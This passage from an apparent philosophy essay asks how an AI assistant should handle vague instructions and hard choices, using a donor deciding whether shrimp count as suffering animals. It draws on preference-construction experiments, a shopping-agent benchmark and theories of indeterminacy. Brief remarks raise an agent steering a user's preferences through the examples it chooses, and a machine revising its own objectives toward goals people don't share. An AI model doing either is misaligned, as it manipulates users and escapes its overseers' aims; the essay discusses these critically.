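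Kalish (1992) put nearly this question to 20 Michigan undergraduates in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*. In one example, John says that a strange animal is a bird and Jane says it isn't. The students judged whether one of them had to be factually wrong or whether people could legitimately disagree. They rarely accepted disagreement about categories with strict definitions, such as even numbers, and mostly accepted it about words like "tall" and "friendly". Animals fell in between, with 20% accepting disagreement about dogs and 42% about lizards. Ordinary people can apparently answer a plain version of the question that Wang thinks requires expertise.

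But their answers aren't proof. In a pilot, many of those who accepted disagreement about animals thought the two speakers might be using different criteria, such as appearance and biology. That is closer to ambiguity, and John and Jane could clear it up by saying which they meant. A zoologist might also tell the 42% that the question about the lizard had a factual answer.

Not all philosophers accept Wright's sign either. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives the example of a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy". Someone who learns this should stop believing that the ferry is seaworthy, even if nobody can prove that it isn't.

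### If every borderline case has a hidden answer

Epistemicists would say that all these signs point to ignorance. On Williamson's view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. This sounds incredible, but it keeps ordinary logic intact. Supervaluationists have to say that "the blob is pink or red" can be true when neither part is true, which Flanigan and Halstead find problematic. Epistemicists can also explain why nobody knows where the boundary is. It depends on how people use the word, and a slight change in use would move it without anyone noticing, so someone who placed it correctly would only have been lucky.

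Flanigan and Halstead argue that if hard comparisons are borderline cases of words like "better", and epistemicism is true, then the options are comparable. The small-improvement argument would then show only that we don't know the ranking, not that there isn't one. They don't defend either assumption. *Epistemicism and Commensurability* defends an epistemicist account of these comparisons, which Wang describes as a minority position.

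Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, objects that people who won't say whether a two-thirds-full glass is "pretty full" seem to be in a different state from people who won't say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Even someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass wouldn't want to answer. Epistemicists, who believe vague words have hidden boundaries, can reply that this person still doesn't know where the boundary lies, so the objection probably won't persuade them. Égré thinks the best account of vague words combines open meaning with ignorance.

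An agent may not need to decide whether a vague word has a hidden boundary or no settled one. If "suffering" has a hidden boundary, the donor can't see it either, so the donor's reply carries no information about it. An assistant that considered the two precise meanings equally likely would value the shrimp project at 50 before and after the reply. The value of information would be zero, down from 5 points when the donor knew the answer, and asking would still subtract 1 point. The assistant could sensibly ask what the donor wants done with the money, but it shouldn't expect the donor to know what the word requires.

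The two views differ over whether the donor's reply can be wrong. On the epistemicist view, the donor might choose the narrow reading when their original words required the broad one, and nobody could ever discover the mistake. So in practice, the agent needs to tell whether a question has an answer that someone could find out.

### When there is no time to ask

Ruth Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. Wang thinks this won't work in many settings. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one trip, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Wang expects similar trouble in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. The objection is weaker where choices are rare or not urgent, such as a donation that can usually wait a day.

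The best reply is that people can make the decision in advance, as in Wang's own example of liver transplants. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, each balancing total deaths against regional differences in access. They left the choice of policy to the people responsible. Once those people have chosen, the rule ranks patients automatically whenever a liver arrives. Dobbe and colleagues similarly want the people a system affects to be able to dissent while developers are designing, training and deploying it.

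A rule made in advance covers only the trade-offs that somebody foresaw, so the car also needs a cautious default for the rest, such as slowing down. The Identification Problem also arises at the design stage, because someone has to notice which trade-offs are hard before asking anyone about them. But designers have more time than a moving car. They could run a slow, compute-heavy ensemble on thousands of simulated trips, and ask the people who will share the road about the cases where its models disagree.

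## Do people already have the preference they are asked about?

The donor may have a preference about where the money goes even if the words "animal suffering" don't determine whether shrimp are included. The assistant could then ask for that preference without settling what the words mean. But the donor may never have thought about shrimp, and psychologists and economists have disagreed for decades about what people are doing when they answer such a question.

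### Retrieved, discovered or constructed

Many systems that learn what users want assume the simplest view, that people store their preferences and a question retrieves them. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a written profile of someone's taste in films. They delete one piece of information at a time and train a language model to ask the question that would recover it. A second model plays the user by answering from the full profile, which no question can change, and replies "I don't know" if the profile has no answer.

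In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable and coherent preferences but don't always know what they are. Under this discovered preference hypothesis, people may choose erratically when a task is new, but with practice and enough at stake they work out what they wanted all along. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste. Someone who likes their first oyster has presumably discovered a preference, whereas someone who learns to like oysters over a year has gained a new one.

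Psychologists such as Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, and the consumer researcher James Bettman, argued that people often have no answer ready. Instead, they put one together when asked, using whatever the question and the options bring to mind, a process called preference construction. If this is right, a badly worded question can help form the donor's preference as well as garble it.

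### Two questions that give opposite rankings

People often give different answers when asked for the same preference in two ways, which shouldn't happen if they were simply retrieving a preference they already had. For example, experiments typically find that when people compare gambles like an 80% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $80, many choose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews these experiments and reports that people quite often choose the gamble they value less.

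Braga gives two possible explanations: people's preferences may be circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or their ranking may depend on how they are asked. Either would be a major departure from the standard theory of rational choice. The second is a bigger problem for an assistant, because it has to choose some way of asking. For example, a donor might pick the hen project when asked to choose one, then give the shrimp project the larger share when asked to divide the money.

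Supporters of the discovery view can argue that such reversals are errors in what people say and don't contradict the standard theory. Braga and Starmer (2005) examine this interpretation in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. If it is right, the errors should shrink with experience. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Sugden recalls testing this with colleagues around 2000. They found that violations of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, often persisted after people had repeated the tasks for real money.

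The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also objected to Plott's method, which explains choices by rationality where possible and uses psychology only to explain failures of rationality. Kahneman compared this use of psychology to a theory of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the illusion reveals a cue they also use when they judge distances correctly. Similarly, the process that produces inconsistent choices may also produce consistent ones.

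### Arbitrary prices that fit together

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked comes from six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In the first, 55 business students looked at products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay. They had a reason to answer carefully because they could end up buying a product on the terms they stated.

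Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper accessory (a trackball) and valued the better wine more than the ordinary one. The students seemed to know which item they preferred, but not how much it was worth to them.

The other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. People heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. In most of these experiments, they considered a hypothetical offer and then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise again. The sixth experiment left out money and had people choose between hearing the noise and drinking vinegar mixed with Gatorade.

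| What people valued | Participants | After a low first number | After a high first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise lasting up to a minute | 132 | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| Noise lasting up to ten minutes | 90 | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 30 seconds of noise, sold by auction | 53 | 38¢ | $1.32 |
| Longest noise they preferred to the drink | 59 | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

In the first of the noise experiments, people asked for amounts that made sense relative to their own earlier answers, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds of noise, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for a minute. But the starting level depended on the first number they saw, and the gap between the groups that saw different numbers didn't close over nine rounds. Anyone who saw only one person's prices would think they reflected a settled dislike of noise, because the effect of the first number shows only when the groups are compared.

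Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they are first asked whether they would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, either answer fits their range. If they say yes, they will then price the rare wine above $25 to be consistent with that answer.

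Another experiment supports this account. Forty-four students priced three different noises, each after a hypothetical offer. One group considered offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered 90, 50 and then 10 cents. For the third noise, the group that started at 10 cents wanted 45 cents and the group that started at 90 wanted 63, so the first offer had more influence than the latest one. If the students had taken the offers as information about what the noises were worth, the order shouldn't have mattered.

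The auction made no difference to the gap either. Groups of six to eight people bid against each other. Bids within a group moved closer together as people learned from each other, but everyone in the group had heard the same arbitrary number. The lowest bidders, who had to listen to the noise, received an average of 59 cents per noise in the groups that started with a high number and 8 cents in the others.

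Students' social security numbers had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering spoiled milk. This suggests that people do have some preferences before anyone asks, but often have no set rate for trading one thing against another. The weights in a robot's reward function are rates of this kind, so robots that ask people to compare movements may be learning rates that their own first question helped to set.

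### What the replications found

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, by Maniadis, Tufano and List, repeated the first noise experiment. The high number raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect, and the result was also compatible with no effect. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their research blog Data Colada, that this was not a failed replication, because nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to push them down. The new estimate was 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible upper limit of 0.64. The original estimate was 0.94, so the first report may have overstated the effect even if it is real.

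Uri repeats the social security experiment with students every year, and the post counts this among the successful replications. But Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects for common goods. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe earlier results on preferences as inconsistent and those on classic anchoring tasks as robust. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stays large after a correction for unpublished studies. That average covers many kinds of judgment, so it doesn't show how easily a number changes someone's valuation. An arbitrary number probably can change a valuation, but less reliably than the 2003 experiments suggest.

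Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested the discovery hypothesis more directly. Two hundred students in small, randomly assigned groups stated how much they would need to be paid to drink vinegar mixed with Lucozade. The middle bid set the price, everyone who had bid less drank the mixture, and the group repeated this until it had done six rounds. If people were discovering what they already preferred, the average bid should have stayed about the same from group to group. The rival "shaping" hypothesis holds that people with vague preferences adjust towards the last price they saw:

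$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \theta\,(p_{t-1} - b_{t-1})$$

Here $b_t$ is a person's bid in round $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is the previous price, and $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 0.5, someone who bid £1 and saw a price of 60p will bid 80p next.

Each group moved towards its own price, although nobody had any reason to think that other people's dislike of vinegar was relevant to their own. Group membership accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round, no more than chance would produce, and for 57% in the sixth. Tufano also tried to anchor the students with arbitrary prices, but this had no effect. Tufano adds that an experiment by Braga and others found no significant drift of this kind, so shaping doesn't always occur either.

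### Features that need more than a question

Researchers have begun to build AI tests around users who don't yet know what they want. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out that most tests assume an expert who can answer any question about the task. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can state a price and a size, but can't say how deep the lugs (the ridges on the sole) should be if they have never heard of lugs.

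Their model of such a user, CoPref, sorts the features of a product into three types, which it borrows from the economics of information:

| Type | What the user needs before forming a preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search feature | Only a question | Price |
| Experience feature | Examples to react to | Whether a film builds tension slowly |
| Credence feature | A technical explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

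A CoPref user begins with preferences about a few features and forms others only when the agent takes the right action. If lug depth is a credence feature for that user, asking about it adds nothing. Examples and explanations also work for search features, because the user could already answer questions about them.

Saracay and colleagues tested whether people already have these preferences by asking 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. An online form asked what they wanted for each of ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation, after which the form asked again. None answered for every feature without help, and 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Every feature except gender was easy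 for some people and harder for others.

The study shows that people want help with some questions, which is a problem for agents that ask without offering any. It is weaker evidence that the help produced a preference. The researchers counted any written reply as a preference and didn't check whether people still had that preference later. They also had no comparison group that was asked the same question twice without help, so some participants may have written something just because they were asked again. A person who picks a V-neck after seeing four necklines might have remembered a preference, discovered one or made one up.

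### CoShop and the agents that never explain

Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref in a shopping test, CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user's target is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features on which they have formed a preference. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, so it has to find the target and leave the user able to recognize it.

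Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time in conversation with CoPref users. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question was enough to reveal any preference, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
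| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

These aren't the strongest models of late 2026, but their mistakes are informative. The prompt described the three types of feature, but none of the models gave technical explanations without being asked. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1 mini is smaller and older, but it used all five turns and showed more examples, which may be why it did best on films and books.

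The agents also wasted many of their examples by describing only the features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalog, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. Sometimes the agent found the right item but the user didn't recognize it. For clothes, GPT-5.2 recommended the target in 65% of cases, but users chose it in only 56%.

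The exact scores depend on a rough way of classifying features. Saracay and colleagues inferred each feature's type for each user from that user's past purchases and ratings. They classified a feature as a search feature if the user chose it much more often than its frequency in the catalog would predict, and as a credence feature if it was rare or the user tended to avoid it. By this rule, all 100 book users needed a technical explanation before they could have a preference about the author. The scores also depend on a language model that identified which feature each of the agent's questions referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time.

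### A target that never moves

Although Saracay and colleagues describe CoPref as a model of preference construction, it is closer to Plott's idea of discovery. The user's preferred value for a feature $f$ is

$$\text{preferred value of } f = \phi_f(x^*)$$

where $x^*$ is the target item and $\phi_f(x^*)$ is the value that item has on the feature. Both exist before the conversation starts. The agent can affect how many of these values the user becomes aware of, but not what they are. If the target is a narrow boot and the agent shows only wide ones, a CoPref user will still conclude that they want a narrow boot. A real customer might decide that wide boots are fine.

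CoPref users also never forget or revise a preference. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may do both, and say that these simplifications make the users easier to work with. CoPref therefore models people learning preferences they already have, but not people forming new ones, so CoShop can penalize an agent for teaching the user too little but not for talking the user into something.

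The choice of examples can matter even when people are discovering a preference. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) notes that firms and platforms often design the experiences from which consumers learn their tastes. An agent could deliberately steer its user through the examples it shows, and even an honest agent has to leave some examples out.

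CoPref would treat shrimp suffering as a credence feature for the donor. The assistant would explain what biologists know about shrimp nerves, and the donor would then realize that they had wanted the narrow or the broad meaning all along. That may happen, but the explanation might also give the donor a view they didn't have before, and a CoPref simulation can't represent the difference between the two cases.

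### How to recognize a discovery

If a person keeps giving the same answer, an assistant could take that as a sign that they had it before being asked. Experience does seem to settle people's choices. In *Preference discovery* (2025), participants learned by trial and error how much they would gain from fictitious goods, and they changed their minds mainly in the early rounds. The experimenters had fixed those gains in advance, so there were preferences to discover, but participants didn't discover them fully. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows that choices eventually stabilize, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences, because trying new things is costly and people stop too soon. Constructed preferences can also be stable, as the noise prices were. A stable answer is therefore weak evidence that the preference already existed, unless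 people who started from different places end up with the same answer.

A preference is more likely to have existed already if it stays the same when the question changes. The annoyance rankings passed this test, but the prices failed it. The test is harder to run on one person, because someone who remembers their first answer may adjust the second to match. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. Ariely and colleagues explain that people respond much more to the number of lakes when they judge both amounts. An assistant that asked the donor about one shrimp farm and then about a thousand would probably get two answers that fit together, even if the donor had no view beforehand. It would learn more by leaving time between the questions or by trying different wordings on different people.

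The third sign is that the person, on seeing their conflicting answers, recognizes one as their own. Kahneman described such a case in a 2015 email to Sugden. People often say that they wouldn't buy a second theater ticket after losing the first, but would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. When Kahneman asked about the lost ticket and then the lost cash, people often changed their first answer and said they would buy another ticket. When he asked about the cash first, they said they would buy a ticket in both cases. They seemed to regard their answer about the cash as truer.

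In another problem, people choose differently between the same two policies depending on whether the question describes lives saved or lives lost. In what he called informal observations, Kahneman found that people who noticed this conflict in their own answers were dumbfounded, and neither answer felt more like their real preference. He concluded that for some choices the "true self" has no answer. Sugden doubts that people have true selves to consult, because their view of which answer is truer may also depend on how the question is asked.

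Recognition is still the most useful of these signs for an assistant with only one donor. The assistant could ask which project to fund, ask a few days later how to divide the money, and show the donor both answers if they conflict. A large gift would justify the extra questions, but a small one might not. If the donor says at once that one answer was a slip, the assistant has probably found a preference that was already there. If neither answer seems truer to the donor, asking again won't uncover a preference, and the donor will have to decide.

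## If the answer creates the value, what kind of act is it?

Suppose the assistant asks whether shrimp count, and the donor thinks for a minute and says yes. Was the broad reading right because the donor chose it, or did the donor choose it because it was right? This is a version of a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

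A donor who has only left out a detail replies by reporting something that was already true, and can get it wrong. Someone who meant farm animals might misremember and say pets. But nothing in the facts or the donor's words settled whether shrimp count, so there was nothing to report. If the reply makes a difference, it does so by changing something, and philosophers disagree about whether that is what the words mean, what the donor believes, or what the donor has reason to do.

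### A verdict that goes on the record

In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a game with a running score. The score includes what the speakers take for granted and how strictly they are using their words. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standards are loose, and the next speaker can get away with calling France hexagonal. A speaker who has just insisted that Italy isn't really boot-shaped can't get away with saying that about France.

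Stewart Shapiro applied this idea to vague words in 2006. On his account, competent speakers can go either way on a borderline case without misusing the word or getting a fact wrong. Their verdict then goes on the conversation's record, and what they say later has to fit it until somebody takes it back. A donor who has said that shrimp count can't, without taking that back, exclude an animal that has the same nerves and reacts more strongly to injury.

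On this account, the broad reading is right because the donor chose it, but the donor's choice can settle only borderline cases. This limit avoids a classic objection to the view that the gods' love makes things pious, which is that the gods could then make anything pious. The donor can't make a wounded dog's pain stop counting, or make a new roof for the opera house count as reducing animal suffering, because those cases were never borderline.

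The donor has changed only what a phrase means in one conversation. That is enough if the assistant only needed to know how to read an instruction. It doesn't help a donor who is wondering which project deserves the money, because permission to use a word either way doesn't answer that question. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) objects similarly to explaining hard choices by vague language, because such choices don't seem to be about what words mean.

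### Acting on one precisification

Williams applies Shapiro's record to actions as well as words. Under Caprice, either project is permissible, because each is best on one precisification. Under Randomize, each project has a 50% chance of being chosen if the two precisifications have equal weight.

Both rules go wrong if the donor applies them anew to each choice. Suppose the donor chooses the broad precisification and funds the shrimp project. The next day, the charity offers to cancel it and run a slightly smaller hen project instead.

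| What the donor ends up funding | Value on the narrow precisification | Value on the broad precisification |
|---|---|---|
| The original hen project | 10 | 10 |
| The shrimp project | 0 | 100 |
| Shrimp, then the smaller hen project | 9 | 9 |

Switching is best on the narrow precisification, so Caprice permits it. But a donor who funds shrimp and then switches ends up with 9 on both precisifications when they could have had 10. If donors chose at random each time, a quarter of them would end up this way. Williams makes the same point with Alpha, who might invest for Omega's benefit and then sell the investment back for half the price.

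The solution is to keep a list of the precisifications that haven't been ruled out. The list starts with all of them, and each act removes those on which that act wasn't permissible. Funding shrimp removes the narrow precisification, so the donor should refuse the later offer. The donor can choose freely the first time, but later choices have to be consistent with earlier ones.

### Ninety-nine color patches

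Williams shows how much early answers can constrain later ones by imagining 99 color patches that run from almost definitely red to almost definitely not red. There are 100 places to draw the line, counting one before the first patch and one after the last, and a simple model gives them equal weight. Patch 1 counts as red under 99 of the 100 lines. If someone calls it red, they rule out the other line, so patch 2 counts as red under 98 of the remaining 99, and so on.

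| Patch | Chance of "red" if asked about it first | Chance of "red" after calling every earlier patch red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 98% |
| 91 | 9% | 90% |
| 97 | 3% | 75% |
| 99 | 1% | 50% |

Patch 91 is distinctly orange, but someone who has called the first 90 patches red will probably call it red too. Only 10% of people get that far, because there is a small chance of switching at every patch. The pressure also works in the other direction. Someone who starts at the orange end and has called everything down to patch 4 "not red" has a 75% chance of saying the same about patch 3, which looks almost definitely red. A donor who has already included fish, crabs and shrimp might feel similar pressure to include krill.

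In this model, the order of the questions doesn't change where people draw the line on average. Patch 91 has a 9% chance of ending up red whichever end they start from. Real people may be easier to influence, since an arbitrary first number shifted the average price in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues.

Williams doubts that the model fits people's behavior exactly. It may make "red" too likely near the end, and people who finally say "not red" often go back and relabel the last few patches. The model can't explain this relabeling because it never restores a line it has struck out. Shapiro's record can explain it because speakers may take back a verdict.

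### Making up one's mind

A donor who funds shrimp welfare and from then on acts as if shrimp suffer could be doing one of two things. They may still have no view about shrimp and use the record of that choice only to keep later choices consistent with it. Or they may be doing what Williams calls mind-making, which is forming a real belief that shrimp suffer while knowing that they had no grounds for choosing it over the alternative.

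Mind-making leads to an odd answer to Socrates' question. The donor now believes that shrimp suffered all along, so they will say they chose the broad reading because it was right. If they had happened to fund hens, they would say the same about the narrow reading. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams accepts this and says that such people must regard their groundless judgement as having hit on the truth.

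Williams suggests that the belief might even be a response to evidence. Donors who assume that they act rationally can infer from having funded shrimp that funding shrimp was rational. But a donor who had funded hens could reason the same way to the opposite conclusion, so this looks more like rationalization. Williams finds mind-making attractive, partly because it answers a puzzle of Adam Elga's about delaying a choice, but doesn't want the whole framework to depend on it. An assistant needs only the bookkeeping to avoid the trap of switching to the smaller hen project.

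On either interpretation, Williams distinguishes choosing at random from flipping a coin. A donor who chooses at random still chooses hens or shrimp, which rules out a precisification, but one who lets a coin decide has chosen neither, so rules out nothing and could still fall into the trap the next day. Flipping a coin also isn't best on either precisification. On average it is worth 5 on the narrow one, where hens are worth 10, and 55 on the broad one, where shrimp are worth 100. Caprice therefore forbids flipping, even for a small payment.

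For the same reason, Caprice forbids dividing the money equally if half the money does half the good. Williams similarly accepts that if it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, doctors may give the best treatment or none, but not a cheap and mediocre one. The ban on splitting is a serious problem for the theory, since many donors would think splitting the gift was the most sensible choice.

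### Committing to an option

Chang thinks an answer can create a reason. For Chang, two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference doesn't favor either one. This can happen when they are very different in kind but close in overall value, like a career in philosophy and a career in law. The donor might stop worrying about the words "animal suffering" and find that the two projects themselves are on a par as uses of the money.

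Most reasons come from facts about the options, and Chang calls these "given reasons". When they leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one by putting their will behind one of its features. For example, the donor might commit to helping as many animals as possible. This creates what Chang calls a "will-based reason", and the donor may now have most reason overall to fund shrimp. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives another example from a 2025 talk by Chang, in which committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend your life with.

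So on Chang's account, the shrimp project can be the right one for the donor because they chose it. Some followers of Kant hold that all practical reasons come from the will, but Chang objects that people could then give themselves reasons to maim and murder. On Chang's view, a commitment can only work within the constraints of the given reasons, so it couldn't justify a clearly worse project.

Chang argues that commitments create reasons. To commit, on this view, is to will something to be a reason, which is different from believing, wanting or planning. People who do this presuppose that they can succeed, as they do when they stipulate what a new word means. A promise gives someone a reason because there is already a principle that people should keep their promises. Chang finds it implausible that a similar principle lies behind commitments, and concludes that if commitments change our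 reasons, they must do so by themselves. But people might presuppose that they can create reasons and be wrong. Chang adds that without this power we would be slaves to reasons from outside us. This helps explain why we might want the power, but gives less support to the claim that we have it.

Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, offers a simpler view. If people's reasons are based on their desires, then resolving a hard choice by deliberating means coming to desire one option more. The donor would need no special power of the will. Their reply would express a preference they had just constructed, and that preference would give them a reason for their choice.

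People can also drift instead of committing, which means choosing an option without putting themselves behind any feature of it, perhaps because it is easiest or would please their parents. Chang counts drifting as rational. This is a problem for an assistant, because a donor who commits and a donor who drifts might both type "shrimp". To tell them apart, the assistant would at least have to ask why.

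### Does indeterminacy call for a person too?

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that machines should recognize hard choices, where the options are on a par, and get a person's input on them. Chang thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, flipping a coin is never permissible in these cases, but always permissible when the options are uncertain or incomparable, or when it is indeterminate which one is right. If Chang is right, an assistant could flip a coin to settle what "animal suffering" means, and would need the donor's input only if the projects were on a par.

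Williams disagrees, and thinks conflicts of value are a kind of indeterminacy, in which nothing settles exactly how much weight each value should get. As with Wang's ensemble, a range of acceptable weights is enough to pass the small-improvement test, so Williams can explain these choices without parity.

Chang's main objection is that a hard choice leaves people wondering whether they did the right thing, whereas settling a borderline case doesn't. In an example that Williams quotes, Jack has to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile. Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair and has nothing left to wonder about afterwards.

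Williams replies that Jack doesn't worry because nothing is at stake. In another version of the Cabinet story, Alpha receives some goods and must decide whether Omega or a bystander called Beta will do forced labor in return. Omega's labor would be twice as hard and last twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, Omega should do it, because the labor would fall to the person who got the goods. If not, Beta should, because Beta would suffer less. It is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, but flipping a coin seems callous, and Alpha might well keep worrying about the decision.

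This worry differs from ordinary regret. Someone who can save only one of two cats from a fire may grieve for the other without thinking they chose wrongly, but Alpha can't be so sure. Although a neutral critic has no grounds to condemn Alpha's decision, someone who faced the same choice and decided the other way will think Alpha got it wrong. Since they both used the same method and reached opposite conclusions, Alpha has to admit that the method is unreliable and will be tempted to reopen the question.

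Williams seems right about coins, since it is hard to see why Alpha may leave Beta's fate to a coin just because the difficulty comes from an indeterminate fact about identity. In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, Chang holds that two desserts can be on a par, and the interviewer agrees that simply flipping a coin between them doesn't seem right. Wang sees nothing wrong with flipping one for Lisbon or Barcelona, and many travelers would probably agree. How much is at stake therefore seems to matter more than whether the options are on a par. *Hard choices and ultimate ends* (2024) takes the middle position that some ways of choosing arbitrarily are legitimate in a hard choice and others aren't.

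None of this proves that parity is a kind of indeterminacy, since two different things could both make a coin flip callous. But it weakens the case for asking only in cases of parity. If a large gift depends on what "animal suffering" covers, the assistant should ask the donor even if the only difficulty is that the term's meaning is indeterminate.

### May the donor change their mind?

Suppose the donor funds shrimp this year and wants to fund hens next year, although nothing else has changed. On Shapiro's account, the donor can take back the earlier verdict or start a new conversation with a new record. An assistant that stored "shrimp count" as a permanent definition would give one remark too much authority.

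Williams's theory is stricter. It forbids the two gifts together because no single precisification makes shrimp the best choice one year and hens the best choice the next. This seems too strict. Over two years, alternating is worth 10 on the narrow precisification and 110 on the broad one, while funding hens both times is worth 20 on each. Alternating is therefore worse on only one precisification, whereas the donor in the earlier trap lost out on both. A weaker rule would forbid only combinations that are worse than some alternative on every precisification, so the donor could alternate.

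Chang's commitments bind people least. They can disappear the next moment, as when someone gets cold feet before a wedding, although a broken engagement or a divorce may still have bad consequences. But in a 2005 article that Williams cites, Chang considers someone who trades a good option for one on a par with it, then trades that for a slightly worse version of the first. Each trade seems permissible, but the person ends up with something worse than they started with. Chang concludes that when options are on a par, which one a person may choose depends on their other choices.

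An assistant should therefore usually accept a donor's new answer. It should object if the old and new answers together would leave the donor worse off no matter what "suffering" means, as when the donor cancels the shrimp project for the smaller hen project.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang's team is building simple models of such a system. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would say what matters most. Their answer would shape the outcome and the algorithm from then on. But if a commitment can lapse at any moment, a system that turns it into a fixed weight may keep acting on it after the committee has dropped it. The system would need to record who made the commitment and give them an easy way to withdraw it.

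### Could a machine do it instead?

Wang argues that even an AI agent that could recognize a hard choice would struggle to resolve it, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means forming a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. An agent that picks an option with a coin or a fixed formula still has no preference. If Sartre's student had thought it over and decided to join the Free French, he would have remade himself in the process. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent change its own objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes.

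How much this matters depends on what the answer is supposed to do. A language model can record a verdict. If the assistant writes "I'll count shrimp as animals that can suffer" and the donor doesn't object, they may both treat it as settled from then on. A simple program can also follow Williams's rules, by selecting a precisification at random and ruling out the others. This resembles flipping a coin, but the program avoids the trap because it sticks to the result. Mind-making would require the machine to have beliefs, which is more contentious.

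Chang thinks that no machine can commit on a person's behalf, even if it can predict what they would commit to. Wang leaves open whether we should want machines that resolve hard choices for themselves. A machine that could revise its own objectives might come to pursue goals we don't share, its decisions would be harder to interpret, and we may want to reserve some value trade-offs for people anyway. But an agent that chooses at random is partly released from responsibility, because the choice no longer comes from its own internal states. Wang argues that if we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they will have to be able to resolve them. Wang admits this is a big "if", since most philosophers seem skeptical that AI agents could be accountable.

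Even if a machine could resolve the choice, it would be forming its own preference, not the donor's. In the *Cherwell* interview, Chang compares relying on AI to letting your parents choose your career, spouse and city. Their choices might not be bad, since the options are on a par, but you would become the person they wanted you to be. This objection seems stronger when applied to a whole life than to one donation. A donor might also commit to leaving such choices to the assistant, as people sometimes do with a trusted friend, and it isn't clear that Chang's argument rules this out.

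## Why ask when no answer is already true, or when the answer can be predicted?

An assistant normally asks to learn something. But if nothing settles whether shrimp count, the donor has no answer to give, and if the assistant can already predict the donor's reply, it has nothing to find out. In both cases the assistant still loses 1 point for asking, so an assistant that asks only to learn will not ask.

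### Elga's delay puzzle

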